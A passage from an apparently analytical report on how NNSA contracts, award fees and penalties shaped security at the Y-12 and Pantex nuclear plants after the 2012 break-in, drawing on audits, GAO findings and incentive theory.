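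The larger dispute concerned Argus, an alarm and access-control system that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had designed. NNSA wanted it to become the standard at its sites, B&W Y-12 was installing it, and the guards would have to use it. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), users raised concerns in June 2011, almost six months before the site began to switch over. The screen maps showed clutter such as parking lots, and their labels did not match the ones that operators knew. By September the list of discrepancies had almost 150 entries, and a month later it had almost 200, of which 36 were critical to the system's operation.

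The project manager put these issues off until after the switch, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. A working group from both companies also identified issues it considered significant for security. The manager classed many of them as enhancements for another department to handle later and, after the break-in, could not say exactly how many had been dealt with.

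The manager was doing well by the usual measures. *Security Upgrade Project Wrapped up at Y-12* (Schneider, 2014) reported that the work finished ahead of schedule and cost $51.8 million against an initial budget of $72 million. But the project had left the old sensors and wiring cabinets in place. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and with the old sensors still attached, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent. The invented example of better sensors and weaker protection is therefore plausible, although the audit did not measure how the extra alarms changed the guards' behaviour.

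NNSA blamed the reduced scope on a shortage of money, since it had made only $80 million available. POGO objected that the project had spent less than 65 percent of that. Both arguments have some merit. The unspent $28 million would have paid for some new sensors, but a review commissioned by the site estimated that meeting all its security needs would cost about $300 million, a figure that NNSA did not accept as firm.

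Splitting security between two companies explains only part of the break-in. The operator or NNSA was responsible for the low priority given to cameras, the shallow tests and the missing repair deadline, and any operator could repeat these failings while employing its own guards. A guard working for any employer might also silence an alarm without looking. The split did more harm where one company needed something from the other. Guards needed to know which cameras were broken and when repair crews would be outside, and they needed someone to act on their list of defects. In each case the other company had little to lose by letting them wait.

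Dividing responsibility also hid the cost of leaving equipment broken. When B&W Y-12 left a camera unrepaired, WSI had to use guard hours to make up for it, so B&W Y-12 did not bear an expense it could have ended by fixing the camera.

### Putting the guards under the operator

On 10 August 2012 NNSA sent B&W Y-12 a notice demanding reasons why the company should keep its contract. Three days later it dropped its own sites from the merged guard contract and announced that the guards would go back into the operating contract for Y-12 and Pantex. It also placed WSI's existing contract under B&W Y-12. Security Magazine reported that WSI lost the work that autumn after an inspector found a leaked written test in one of its patrol cars. This put the guards under B&W Y-12, the company that had left the camera broken, although it removed three senior executives and later lost part of its fee.

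Bidders for the new operating contract had 30 days to add the guards to their proposals. NNSA chose Consolidated Nuclear Security, a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel, and officials said that a single contract would help establish "unity of command" (Huotari, 2013, *Security breach given ‘due consideration’ in Y-12, Pantex award*). Under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0001942*, the operator cannot hire a guard firm because it "shall not subcontract protective force services and responsibilities".

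The consortium kept a security specialist by including SOC, a guard firm, as one of its four member companies. A guard firm that owns part of the operator contributes its experience within the single chain of command and shares in the operator's profit, but the customer can no longer replace it separately.

Sensor problems continued after the guards and the equipment came under one company. The Inspector General's 2015 audit examined alarm data from May 2012 to July 2014, and the new arrangement was in place for all but the first few months of that period. False and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled each month. The audit gives no separate figures for the months before the change, so it cannot show whether the change helped. At the time of the audit, nearly half of the significant defects in the alarm system were still unresolved, and the site was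 using extra staff to compensate, at significant cost. Management pointed out that it was replacing the worst sensors first.

GAO reported in 2014 that NNSA headquarters had also restructured its security office twice and had started and then abandoned an inspection programme. Some officials said that NNSA made these changes without the security "road map" that an internal task force had asked for after the break-in.

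The joint contract for Y-12 and Pantex was a different kind of merger. NNSA had set out in 2010, before the break-in, to combine the two plants to cut administrative costs, according to ExchangeMonitor. In November 2021 it awarded a new joint contract worth up to $28 billion. Losing bidders protested, and after a review NNSA (2022) cancelled the award and decided to separate the plants. Its stated reasons, which did not include security, were that the workload at both plants was growing and that each needed its own management's time and attention.

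When NNSA split the management of Pantex and Y-12, it did not return to separate guard contracts. GovCon Wire's *NNSA Seeks Comment on Draft RFP for Pantex Plant Management Operation Contract* (2023) reported that the draft terms for Pantex put armed protective forces under the operator. PanTeXas Deterrence took over Pantex on 1 November 2024. Its members include SOC and BWXT, the successor to Babcock & Wilcox's nuclear business, according to Pantex (2024). The same few firms keep reappearing, which limits what a customer can gain by dismissing one of them. Consolidated Nuclear Security kept Y-12, and the two plants were running separately by 30 September 2025, a year ahead of the original schedule. Its Y-12 contract ends in September 2027, and NNSA plans to award a new one that year, according to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*.

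NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) rates security at Y-12 favourably. It credits the operator with effective responses to unauthorised entries and with a project that cut the protected area by about half, which leaves guards less ground to cover. NNSA bases these judgements partly on the operator's own assurance system. The report also praises the operator for the first tabletop exercise designed to test how the guard force would command its response to the kind of attack the site must be able to defeat. The operator had by then been in charge for eleven years, so putting everyone under one company had not been enough by itself to produce such an exercise.

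### What the contract should settle

Savannah River still has one company running the site and another guarding it, so the contract terms have to work whether one company does both jobs or two companies divide them. For each alarm, the contract should name who maintains the sensor, who investigates the cause, who sends a guard, and which single manager is responsible for the whole response. Where two companies share this work, the customer can measure the time from the first signal until a guard sees the location and hold both companies to the result.

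General duties to cooperate are a poor substitute for a clear division of responsibility. The 2013 contract for Y-12 and Pantex required the operator to "fully cooperate" with any other contractors that NNSA might bring in and to fit its work to theirs. NNSA could also appoint the operator to monitor another company's contract, but the operator could only report breaches, not order anyone to fix them. Both companies in the Argus dispute could have claimed to be cooperating under such terms, since they had a joint working group.

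The contract also needs a list of critical equipment, written with the people who use it. A sensible test is whether losing a device would let an intruder cross a zone unseen. By that test, the broken camera at Y-12 was critical, and managers there reclassified their cameras within 24 hours of the break-in. The list should cover functions as well as devices, so that a camera that still sends a picture but has lost its detection feature counts as broken.

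Repair deadlines matter because they affect how much of the time cameras are out of action. A camera that works for F days on average before it fails and takes R days to return to service is out of action for a share R / (F + R) of the time. The table assumes, for illustration, a site with 100 cameras that each fail after two years on average.

| Time to repair | Cameras out at any moment, on average |
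|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 |
| 10 days | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 20 |

Buying cameras that last twice as long would still leave 11 out of action if repairs took six months. The Department's 24-hour rule applied only to starting a repair, so a contract should also set a deadline for returning the device to service. It should require a second check soon afterwards, because one camera that Y-12 repaired after the break-in failed again within days.

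A compensatory measure should have an expiry date. In 2012 Pantex required federal approval for such measures, but Y-12 did not. Approval that lapses after a fixed period would force someone to justify each extension, and the person who decides should see every other outage in the same area. The customer can also charge the substitute to the budget of whoever is responsible for the repair. Posting a guard at a dead camera around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time employees work, so the repair would soon look cheap. Sending a patrol only when an alarm sounds costs far less, which may be why such measures last.

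A single contractor does not remove the need for such limits. In fiscal year 2025, Y-12 had 65 open compensatory measures for fire protection, only 12 fewer than a year earlier, and NNSA called the backlog unacceptably high. At that pace, the operator would need more than five years to clear it. These measures address fires, not intruders, but the same contractor is responsible for both the broken equipment and the staff who compensate for it.

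The last term is the right to stop work. Guards should be able to halt any repair crew that arrives unannounced. At Y-12, this would have given officers a reason to check who was hammering. Guards also need some power to delay a new system that they cannot use safely. The 2013 contract includes the government's standard stop-work clause, which lets the contracting officer halt work by written order. It also has a clause headed "Stop Work in Event of Imminent Danger", but a cluttered alarm map would hardly count as imminent danger. The contracting officer will not know about such a problem unless someone is free to complain.

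A guard firm with a veto could use it to delay changes that would cut its own jobs. The customer can limit this risk by having the guards submit a written list of critical defects and giving a federal official a few days to rule on it. At Y-12, a federal official would have received a list of 36 defects under this rule in October 2011, nine months before the break-in, and would have had to order repairs or approve in writing going ahead without them.

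## Setting the fee and the penalties

A contract can specify who must repair a camera and by when, but the operator still needs a reason to comply. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer pays for the technicians and parts whether or not the operator meets the deadline, so most of the customer's financial leverage lies in the fee. That leverage is small, since the whole performance fee at Y-12 and Pantex was only about 3 percent of the plants' budget.

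### The award fee, step by step

Federal rules allow an award fee only where the customer cannot usefully set measurable targets in advance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.401 General* (2026) also requires the agency to show that the likely gains justify the cost of monitoring and judging the contractor. Where an inspector can check the result, a performance-based incentive is enough. In 2012, for example, NNSA paid one in full after its staff walked through two Y-12 buildings and confirmed that the operator had fitted hands-free taps in the restrooms. Inspectors cannot check in this way how many thefts a plant's guards have deterred.

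The customer first sets the pool, the most the contractor can earn in the period. It may also pay a base fee regardless of the rating, or it may make the whole fee depend on the rating. Some work has its own pool. For fiscal year 2025, NNSA created one for separating the management of Y-12 from that of Pantex, and the grade for that work did not affect the grade for running the plant.

The performance evaluation plan then divides the pool among goals. NNSA first issued the 2025 plan for Y-12 with these shares:

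| Goal | Share of the pool |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons work | 35% |
| Global nuclear security, such as preventing trafficking in nuclear material | 10% |
| Science and technology | 5% |
| Running the site | 20% |
| Construction and infrastructure | 15% |
| Leadership | 15% |

Security is one of seven objectives under "running the site", along with safety and waste, finance, legal affairs, information technology, emergency management and business operations. If the seven counted equally, security would be worth about 3 percent of the pool, but NNSA gives no weights for them. Poor security could also lower other grades, because NNSA expects the operator to do its weapons work and research securely.

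The weapons goal includes a measurable target of producing eight metal ingots by 30 September 2025 so that NNSA could approve a melting process. The goal that includes security has no such target, so its grade depends entirely on judgement.

NNSA can change a plan during the year if its senior procurement executive and the fee determining official agree. NNSA added the third revision of the 2025 plan to the contract in November 2025, after the fiscal year had ended. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* includes a revision that altered the fee percentages for weapons work and for running the site in the second half of that year. Such changes let NNSA respond to new priorities, but make it harder for a contractor to know in October how much fee its security work can earn by the following September.

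The customer gives the contractor feedback during the year, which leaves time to fix problems, although a warning alone carries no penalty. At Y-12, NNSA gives this feedback twice a year, drawing on its own inspections, outside audits and the operator's assurance system. Before the 2012 break-in, NNSA's local office pointed out that the new Argus alarm system, as installed, did not let staff retrieve data on false alarms. The data became readily available only in August, the month after the break-in.

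After the year ends, the contractor assesses itself. At Y-12, NNSA considers the operator's report, and the operator may ask to present its case to the fee determining official in person, ideally within two weeks. A contractor has an interest in giving a flattering account, and the customer does not always penalise it for doing so. In its evaluation for 2012, NNSA criticised the operator of Sandia for lacking "self-critical analysis" but still awarded it 97.5 percent of its fee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Releases FY 2012 Performance Reviews; Y-12 Marked Down for UPF, Security* (2014).

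Next come the ratings. An award-fee board, a team that the plan identifies, evaluates the contractor and makes a recommendation. The rules fix five ratings and the share of the pool that each allows:

| Rating | Share of the pool | What the contractor must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Exceeded almost all of the significant criteria |
| Very good | 76–90% | Exceeded many of them |
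| Good | 51–75% | Exceeded some of them |
| Satisfactory | No more than 50% | Met the contract's overall requirements |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Failed to meet the overall requirements |

These bands date from an October 2009 Federal Register rule and still apply. A recent overhaul of the procurement rules moved them to section 16.402, and the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 16 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) has the same percentages. Military contracting officers have used the overhauled text since 16 March 2026 under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026).

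A contractor that does exactly what its contract requires earns at most half of the pool. To earn the rest it has to exceed the criteria, which is awkward for a guard force already required to keep every intruder out. Under the rules, the customer also judges cost, schedule and technical performance "in the aggregate", so a contractor loses the whole fee only if its work as a whole is unsatisfactory. A single security failure does not necessarily make it so. The customer may not give the contractor another chance at unearned fee in a later period.

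The percentage chosen within a rating band can change the fee substantially. NNSA's *Pantex and Y-12 FY 2020 Performance Evaluation Report and Fee Determination Letter* (2023) gives the fee at risk for one goal, mainly weapons work, as $13,976,550. NNSA rated the operator "Very Good", which allowed 76 to 90 percent of the fee, and awarded 90 percent. An award of 76 percent would have been nearly $2 million lower.

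The fee determining official makes the final decision. At NNSA this is the Administrator, who heads the agency, or a delegate. About ten weeks after fiscal year 2024 ended, Robbins (2024), a senior NNSA official, reported in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* that the operator of Y-12 and Pantex had earned 92 percent for the year. The customer does not have to negotiate the decision, and a contractor that challenges it in court generally has to show that the official acted arbitrarily.

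Discretion over the fee fills some of the gap in contracts that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, because it lets the customer pay for qualities, such as alertness, that are hard to write into a contract. But the contractor has to guess what the official who sets the fee will value, and the official can reward only what someone has noticed.

### What security is worth to the operator

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a pool of $50 million and time to pursue only one of two improvements. One would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a breach costs a fifth of the pool, or $10 million, the improvement is worth this much a year in expected fee:

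(0.02 − 0.01) × $10 million = $100,000

The other improvement would raise the operator's score by ten points on a goal that carries 35 percent of the pool:

0.10 × 0.35 × $50 million = $1.75 million

The operator earns 17.5 times as much from the work on the larger goal as from the security improvement. A harsher penalty would not close the gap. Even if a breach cost the operator the whole fee pool, the security improvement would be worth only $500,000 a year. The two would pay equally only if a breach cost $175 million, three and a half times the pool, and a customer cannot withhold more fee than it has offered.

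The example leaves out some reasons to care about security. A breach can end a manager's career, and many people who run weapons plants take the danger seriously regardless of the fee. Better security may also raise the ordinary yearly grade. If the seven objectives at Y-12 counted equally, ten more points on security would earn about $143,000 from a $50 million pool. That is more than the expected saving from avoiding a breach but far less than the gain on the weapons goal.

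NNSA partly makes up for the low weight on security by limiting the operator's ratings overall after a significant safety or security event at Y-12. It can also reduce the total fee after a significant failure in any goal. NNSA may soften these penalties if the operator responds well to the incident. The operator therefore faces a small, steady reward for routine security and a larger but uncertain loss if something goes badly wrong.

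A customer can tie far more of the fee to security when security is the contractor's main job. NNSA's *Award Fee Plan* (2011) covers a contract for guards and security systems at the agency's Nevada site in 2012. It assigned 60 percent of the fee to the protective force, 20 percent to general management, 10 percent to security equipment, and 5 percent each to safety and emergency management. The contractor received no base fee. The board would score each goal, multiply the score by the goal's weight, and add the results to get the recommended percentage. A 40-point drop in the guards' score would cut the recommended fee by 24 percent of the pool. At Y-12, the same drop on the security objective would cut it by about 1 percent, again assuming equally weighted objectives. The Nevada weights were only a guide, however, and the official could raise or lower the fee with a written explanation.

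Choosing measures for the 60 percent was harder. The top rating for weapons skills required at least 95 percent of guards to qualify on their first attempt. The top rating for working hours required that no more than 10 percent of guards work over 56 hours a week, but a firm with 40 percent doing so could still be "satisfactory". The rating for tests of alarms and equipment rose with the share of scheduled tests that the firm carried out, although it also had to report the results. For the yearly force-on-force exercise, a live mock attack on the guards, the measure was whether the firm provided and analysed the data, not whether its guards won.

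A firm could often "exceed" a requirement by impressing other people. For general management, it could do so if federal overseers thought its work "best-in-class" or if the site, NNSA or the Department adopted a new procedure because of it. For deploying guards, it had to offer analyses that showed foresight or made better use of its staff. These are reasonable criteria for a manager, but a firm could meet them and still have guards who were slow to answer an alarm.

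NNSA also used the Nevada plan to address divided responsibility. One measure graded the company on how well it worked with any other security contractor on the site. To meet it, the company had to deliver a single, combined product on time. This requirement could help with budgets and plans, but it would not settle who should repair a broken camera.

### The penalty for the 2012 break-in

For the year of the break-in at Y-12, NNSA rated the operator's physical security "Unsatisfactory", citing the failure of both the security system and the guards' response. Security was one topic within a broad objective called Operations, and NNSA first concluded that the operator should earn nothing for the entire objective. It then considered that, in the two months after the break-in, the operator had replaced managers and sensors, shortened repair times and reduced false alarms. Because NNSA had also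 rated the other topics satisfactory or better, it rated Operations as a whole "satisfactory".

Huotari (2013), in *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*, reported that the operator earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million fee, about 59 percent. The break-in cost it $12.2 million, a fifth of the possible fee. NNSA withheld all of the security-related fee and took another $10 million as a general deduction for management. The security-related fee was therefore only about $2.2 million, less than 4 percent of the total. If NNSA had been able to take only that money, the penalty would have been less than a fifth as large.

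The operator lost slightly more, about $12.8 million, for other reasons. NNSA was unhappy with the operator's management of the Uranium Processing Facility, a building for new production equipment. The designers had completed more than three-quarters of the design before they found that the equipment would not fit. The mistake added $539 million to the expected cost and 13 months to the schedule.

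Before the break-in in July 2012, the operator was probably heading for a good security grade. NNSA noted that numerous reviews that year had found a highly effective programme at Y-12, although NNSA's local office had criticised how the operator relaxed security requirements. Without the break-in, NNSA might well have paid most of the $2.2 million despite the broken camera and poor tests.

### Taking back fee already earned

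A standard Department of Energy clause lets the customer cut a contractor's fee after it has earned it. The version that NNSA (2019) used at Y-12 and Pantex, numbered DEAR 970.5215-3, covers failures in safety and in protecting classified information. The contracting officer can make the cut without the contractor's agreement, and its size depends on how serious the failure was. For classified information, the levels are as follows, with an invented $40 million in earned fee to show the scale:

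| Level | Cut in earned fee | On $40 million | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26–100% | $10.4–40 million | Losing Top Secret information, or putting it at risk |
| 2 | 11–25% | $4.4–10 million | Losing Secret information, or putting it at risk |
| 3 | Up to 10% | Up to $4 million | The same for Confidential information, or minor lapses that together show a weakening system |

The 2012 penalty was about 25 percent of what the operator would otherwise have earned, which would put it on the border between levels 1 and 2.

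The clause goes further than an award fee. It applies to the contractor's share of cost savings as well as to its performance fee, and NNSA had expected the savings payments at Y-12 and Pantex to be at least as large as the fee. The customer can invoke the clause when the contractor creates a risk of loss, even if no loss occurs. If a failure comes to light after the yearly decision, the contracting officer can demand the money back or deduct it from a later year's fee.

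It also has limits. Total cuts for a period cannot exceed the fee earned, so the contractor never has to pay from its own capital. The officer must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had over the event, and these can bring the cut below the bottom of the range. All of the security examples concern classified information, so a slow response to a fence breach fits them only loosely. The levels are also inconsistent. A breakdown that could be expected to lead to the loss of Secret nuclear weapons information appears under level 2, while one that has actually led to such a loss appears under the milder level 3.

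Under the clause, failing to report the loss of Top Secret information promptly is itself a level 1 failure, while finding the problem oneself and responding well counts as mitigation. Whether a contractor keeps more of its fee by reporting a loss depends on the chance that the customer would otherwise discover it. Suppose that the customer would take 26 percent of the fee for a loss that the contractor reports, and all of it on discovering one that the contractor hid. A company that cared only about its fee would hide the loss if it thought the chance of discovery was below 26 percent. If the customer instead took 10 percent after an honest report, the company would hide the loss only if it thought the chance was below 10 percent. Leniency towards a contractor that reports its own failures can therefore strengthen the incentive to report.

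Contractors can face civil penalties as well as lost fees. Under 10 CFR Part 824, the Department of Energy can fine its contractors for breaking the rules on protecting classified information. In 1999 Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation, and the government has since raised it for inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Procurement rules generally stop contractors from charging these fines back to the government.

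The best-known case began in October 2006, when police on a drug call found classified material from the Los Alamos laboratory in a former subcontractor employee's home. The Department proposed a $3 million fine for the University of California, which had run the laboratory by itself until that June, and a $300,000 fine for the new operator, a consortium led by the university and Bechtel. Like the fee clause, the rule concerns information, so it is of little use against a guard force that performs badly without putting secrets at risk.

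### Show-cause notices and lost extensions

When a failure is serious enough to put the whole contract in doubt, the customer can send a show-cause notice, which gives the contractor a short time, usually ten days, to explain why the government should not terminate the contract for default. NNSA sent one to B&W Y-12 less than two weeks after the break-in. It also withheld three incentive payments for installing security equipment, worth about $394,000 in total, and warned that it might never pay them.

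A notice threatening to end a contract gets immediate attention from the company's top managers. Carrying out the threat is difficult, because someone has to run the plant and guard the uranium the next morning. B&W Y-12 kept its contract until its successor took over in 2014.

The customer can more easily decline to extend a contract. Many contracts run for a few years and then give the customer an option to continue. Consolidated Nuclear Security, which took over Y-12 and Pantex in 2014, had to earn at least 80 percent of its fee for fiscal year 2019 to gain another two-year option. It had earned 88.5 percent the year before, but for 2019 it earned about 70 percent, or some $28 million, according to ExchangeMonitor. NNSA announced in 2020 that it would let the contract end in September 2021, leaving three years of options unused.

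The complaints behind that score included safety at both plants, the loss of technical staff, cybersecurity, and overtime records that had led to overcharging. Bechtel, the operator's parent company, called the decision surprising and pointed to $758 million in government-confirmed cost savings. A threshold on the total score gives the contractor a strong reason to avoid any large loss of fee, but it does not single out security.

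The threshold can greatly increase the cost of a breach to the operator. In the earlier example with a $50 million pool, suppose that the operator usually earns 90 percent, or $45 million a year, and needs 80 percent to gain a two-year option. A breach that costs a fifth of the pool would reduce its earnings to 70 percent. The operator would lose $10 million at once and another $90 million in fees over the two lost years. Cutting the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point would then be worth $1 million, ten times as much as before, but still less than the $1.75 million from the larger goal. This calculation does not discount later fees, and it assumes that the customer would withhold the option.

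NNSA decided to cut short Consolidated Nuclear Security's ten-year contract to run Y-12, but then cancelled the award to a new operator. Consolidated Nuclear Security is due to run the plant until September 2027, three years longer than the original contract.

Customers also extend contracts for reasons unrelated to performance. When NNSA used its last option at Savannah River in August 2026, its stated purpose was to keep the workforce stable while it reviewed bids for the next contract, according to Bennet. That is a sensible reason, but an extension works best as an incentive when a replacement is ready, because an operator that expects the customer to need it for another year has less to fear from a poor grade.

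### The preference for fixed prices

The next Y-12 contract will be subject to a new federal preference for fixed prices. President Trump signed an executive order on 30 April 2026, and the revised rules in *FAR Overhaul* make fixed-price contracts the default. At the Department of Energy, the agency head or a senior political appointee must approve a written justification for most other contracts worth $10 million or more. Research and development contracts are among the exceptions.

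The requirement took effect on 15 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). Agencies must also justify existing contracts that had at least 18 months left on that date. The current Y-12 contract had less than 15 months left, so it needs no such justification, but its successor will need approval if NNSA wants to keep reimbursing costs, unless an exception applies. The order also directed agencies to review their ten largest contracts without fixed prices and renegotiate them where practicable.

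An agency can still add an award fee to a fixed price. The price then includes a normal profit, and the contractor can earn the award fee on top. If the fee depends only on matters other than cost, the agency needs no special approval. The National Law Review expects such contracts to become more common.

Paying a fixed price for guarding would bring back the danger that the Army met when it hired guards that way, because the company keeps whatever it saves. Suppose a guard contract has a fixed price of $100 million a year and an award-fee pool of $5 million. If the company cuts $2 million from training, the customer has to withhold 40 percent of the pool to cancel the gain, assuming it is certain to notice the cut. If it would notice only half the time, it would have to withhold 80 percent. The customer could offer a larger pool, or specify the training in the contract and check that the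 guards receive it.

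## How fees and ratings change what contractors do

A larger fee for security does little good if the customer cannot observe security well enough to grade it. It can even do harm, because a contractor has limited time and attention and will spend more of both on whatever the customer can measure.

### The multitask model

Most earlier models of incentive pay gave the agent a single task, so the main drawback of paying strongly for results was that the agent's income came to depend partly on luck. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal could measure. In their model, a bonus for a measured task increases effort on that task but pulls effort away from the tasks that nobody can measure.

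Suppose a plant operator divides its managers' time between production, which the customer can count, and security, which it cannot. An extra hour on production is worth P to the customer, and an extra hour on security is worth S. The managers are busy, so each extra hour that a bonus draws into production takes *k* hours away from security. If *k* is 0, the managers find the time elsewhere, and if *k* is 1, all of it comes out of security. Leaving risk aside, the bonus per hour of production that leaves the customer and the operator best off between them is:

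bonus = P − k × S

This is a simplified form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation for one measurable and one unmeasurable task. The table uses invented values, with P at $100 and *k* at one half.

| Value of an extra hour on security | Best bonus per extra hour on production |
|---|---|
| $50 | $75 |
| $150 | $25 |
| $200 or more | None |

In the last row, the customer should pay a flat fee even though it can measure production perfectly. If that measurement were unreliable, the best bonus in the other rows would be even smaller, because a risk-averse contractor wants extra pay for bearing risk.

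Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a job with two tasks, only one of which can be measured. An hour on either task is equally tiring, and the whole job is worthless if the agent neglects the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all the agent's effort to it, so a fixed payment is best. They used this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely pay for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner cannot easily measure care and attention to detail, and a builder racing for a bonus would skimp on them. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, and deadline bonuses are common.

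The argument for fixed pay assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If they earn the same either way, they can divide that work as the customer asks. This is plausible for many guards and engineers, but a company's behaviour depends on its contract. A company that is reimbursed for its costs and paid a fixed fee gains nothing directly from skimping, while one paid a fixed price has the strongest possible incentive to cut costs because it keeps everything it saves. The share of savings that NNSA offered at Y-12 and Pantex falls between the two, and it rewarded the operator for savings, which are much easier to measure than security.

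A customer that cannot pay for security directly can still lower the rewards for whatever competes with security. It can also set rules, such as a minimum number of posts or a maximum working week. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected customers to rely on such rules where performance is hard to judge.

They also found that a principal should give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. That would favour hiring guards separately from the plant operator and paying them a flat fee. But it works only if the tasks can be separated, and at Y-12 the guards depended on cameras that the operator maintained.

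### Overtime at Oak Ridge

In the early 2000s Wackenhut guarded Y-12 and the Department of Energy's other Oak Ridge sites under two almost identical contracts. The Department paid a fixed rate for each regular hour and 50 percent more for each overtime hour. It had asked bidders to leave profit out of these rates and to earn it through an award fee. It set the fee pool as a percentage of labour costs, including the overtime premium, so an overtime hour added 50 percent more to the possible fee than a regular hour did.

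After September 2001 the sites needed more guarding. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Contracts at the Oak Ridge Reservation* (2006) reported that the contracts allowed 27 percent more regular hours and 104 percent more overtime in 2005 than in 2000. The maximum Wackenhut could bill rose from $67 million to over $111 million. For 2005 it could earn an award fee of up to $8.9 million, almost $1 million of which came from the overtime premium. These figures imply that overtime made up roughly a quarter of the hours.

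Wackenhut also gained from its hourly rates. These included a share of fixed costs, such as offices and administration, spread over the number of hours the Department had first ordered. The Department then ordered many more hours at the same rates, so the company kept collecting money for costs it had already covered. The inspectors estimated that this might bring Wackenhut about $1.8 million at Y-12 in 2005, on top of the award fee. The Department's own Oak Ridge office had renegotiated its rates for that year, but NNSA's office at Y-12 had not.

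NNSA replied that the government, not the contractor, controlled overtime, so the fee formula gave the company no reason to increase it. This argument has some merit, because the Department itself had raised the limits on hours. In May 2002 it let guards work up to 72 hours a week, although its own manual recommended no more than 60. Overtime would surely have risen after 2001 under any formula, and the inspectors had no similar site with a different formula to compare.

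The inspectors answered that the government did not control overtime from day to day, so the contract was its main tool for limiting overtime. A company with a new post to fill can hire another guard or give an existing one longer shifts, and this formula favoured longer shifts. The government could count hours but could not measure alertness, and the inspectors did not test whether guards working 72-hour weeks noticed less.

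The Oak Ridge office also argued that if it took the overtime premium out of the formula, the contractor might ask for a higher percentage. Even so, the change would have solved most of the problem, because Wackenhut would have earned no more fee for an overtime hour than for a regular one. Raising the fee from a little over 10 percent of all labour costs to just under 12 percent of labour costs without the premium would have left the company with about the same $8.9 million.

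The Inspector General had pointed out the flaw in June 2000, before most of the increase. In 2006 both offices again declined to remove the premium. The Department added a lower rate for unpredicted overtime that excluded the fixed costs. NNSA's Y-12 office had set a target for unscheduled overtime in 2005, but it did not cover planned overtime.

### What the Army's award fees rewarded

The Army's guard companies had profit built into their fixed prices. Three of the four could also earn an award fee of 5 percent of the contract's yearly value, and the fourth could earn 3 percent. One company offered to take a smaller fee, but Army contracting officials refused because they thought the company needed the full 5 percent as motivation.

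By February 2006 the companies had missed out on $0.42 million of the $18.76 million in fees available, or about 2 percent, according to GAO. Two-thirds of the evaluations had scores of 99 or 100. The plan based 30 percent of the score on controlling access to the base and another 30 percent on the guards' conduct and the Army's image. A company could earn full marks by doing what the contract already required, such as covering the gates and having its guards wear the right uniform. Before the award, an Army lawyer had objected that if the contract's standards were too low, the Army should raise them instead of paying extra.

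At more than half of the 11 installations GAO visited, monitors graded the companies without making all the required inspections. One said he started at 100 and deducted points for any problems, so a monitor who skipped inspections would find nothing to deduct. Another thought going around counting guards was a "waste of time."

The Army's award-fee board raised more than a quarter of the monitors' ratings in the spring 2005 round. One monitor reported that guards at nine control points had failed to spot a fake vehicle pass, and that five guards had broken the rules by firing on a vehicle leaving the base. He gave the company a score of 90. The company appealed, and the board raised the score to 96, which earned the company almost $246,000. If each point was worth 1 percent of the available fee, the company lost only about $10,000 for these failures and any others in that period. Another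 company refused to give its guards the pepper spray its contract required. The board cut that company's score from 99 to 93, but the company still collected more than $100,000.

Army officials told GAO that they liked the award fee because it made the contractors more responsive. It may have, but companies that almost always received the full amount had little to gain by guarding better. In effect, the Army was paying a fixed fee while bearing the administrative cost of an award fee. The contracting officer had to amend every order twice a year, and in one case nobody noticed for more than a year that the Army had overpaid a company by $47,548.

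GAO had recently found the same pattern across the Department of Defense, which often paid most of the available fee regardless of how the work turned out. The Department paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on the contracts GAO examined, and the typical contractor received about 90 percent of what it could earn. The Department also gave many contractors a second chance at fees they had failed to earn.

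Congress responded in 2006 by ordering the Defense Department to tie award fees to results, and in 2008 it extended the requirement to civilian agencies. A rule issued in October 2009 set today's rating bands and ended contractors' second chances at fees they had failed to earn. If the rule's limit for satisfactory work had applied to the Army's guard contracts, companies that did only what their contracts required could have earned at most $9.4 million of the $18.76 million available, instead of the $18.34 million they received.

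### Grades that hardly differ

The 2009 rule raised the standard for a high grade, but it could not make officials give fewer high grades. For fiscal year 2025, NNSA published results for eight contracts to run its laboratories, plants and test site. Exchange Monitor reported that the operators of Y-12, Pantex, Sandia, the Kansas City parts plant and the Nevada test site each earned about 92 percent of their award fee, and that Livermore's earned 91 percent. NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2025) lists 89 percent for both the operator of Los Alamos and Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the latter for its work for NNSA.

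The best and worst results were thus three points apart. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, puts the laboratory's available fee at $51.1 million in *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*, so three points there would be worth about $1.5 million. Grades have not varied much over time either. The operator of Y-12 and Pantex earned about 88 percent of its total fee for fiscal year 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *For CNS in Fiscal 2017, A Little Lag on Life Extension*. The two conspicuously bad years at Y-12 were 2012, after the break-in, and 2019.

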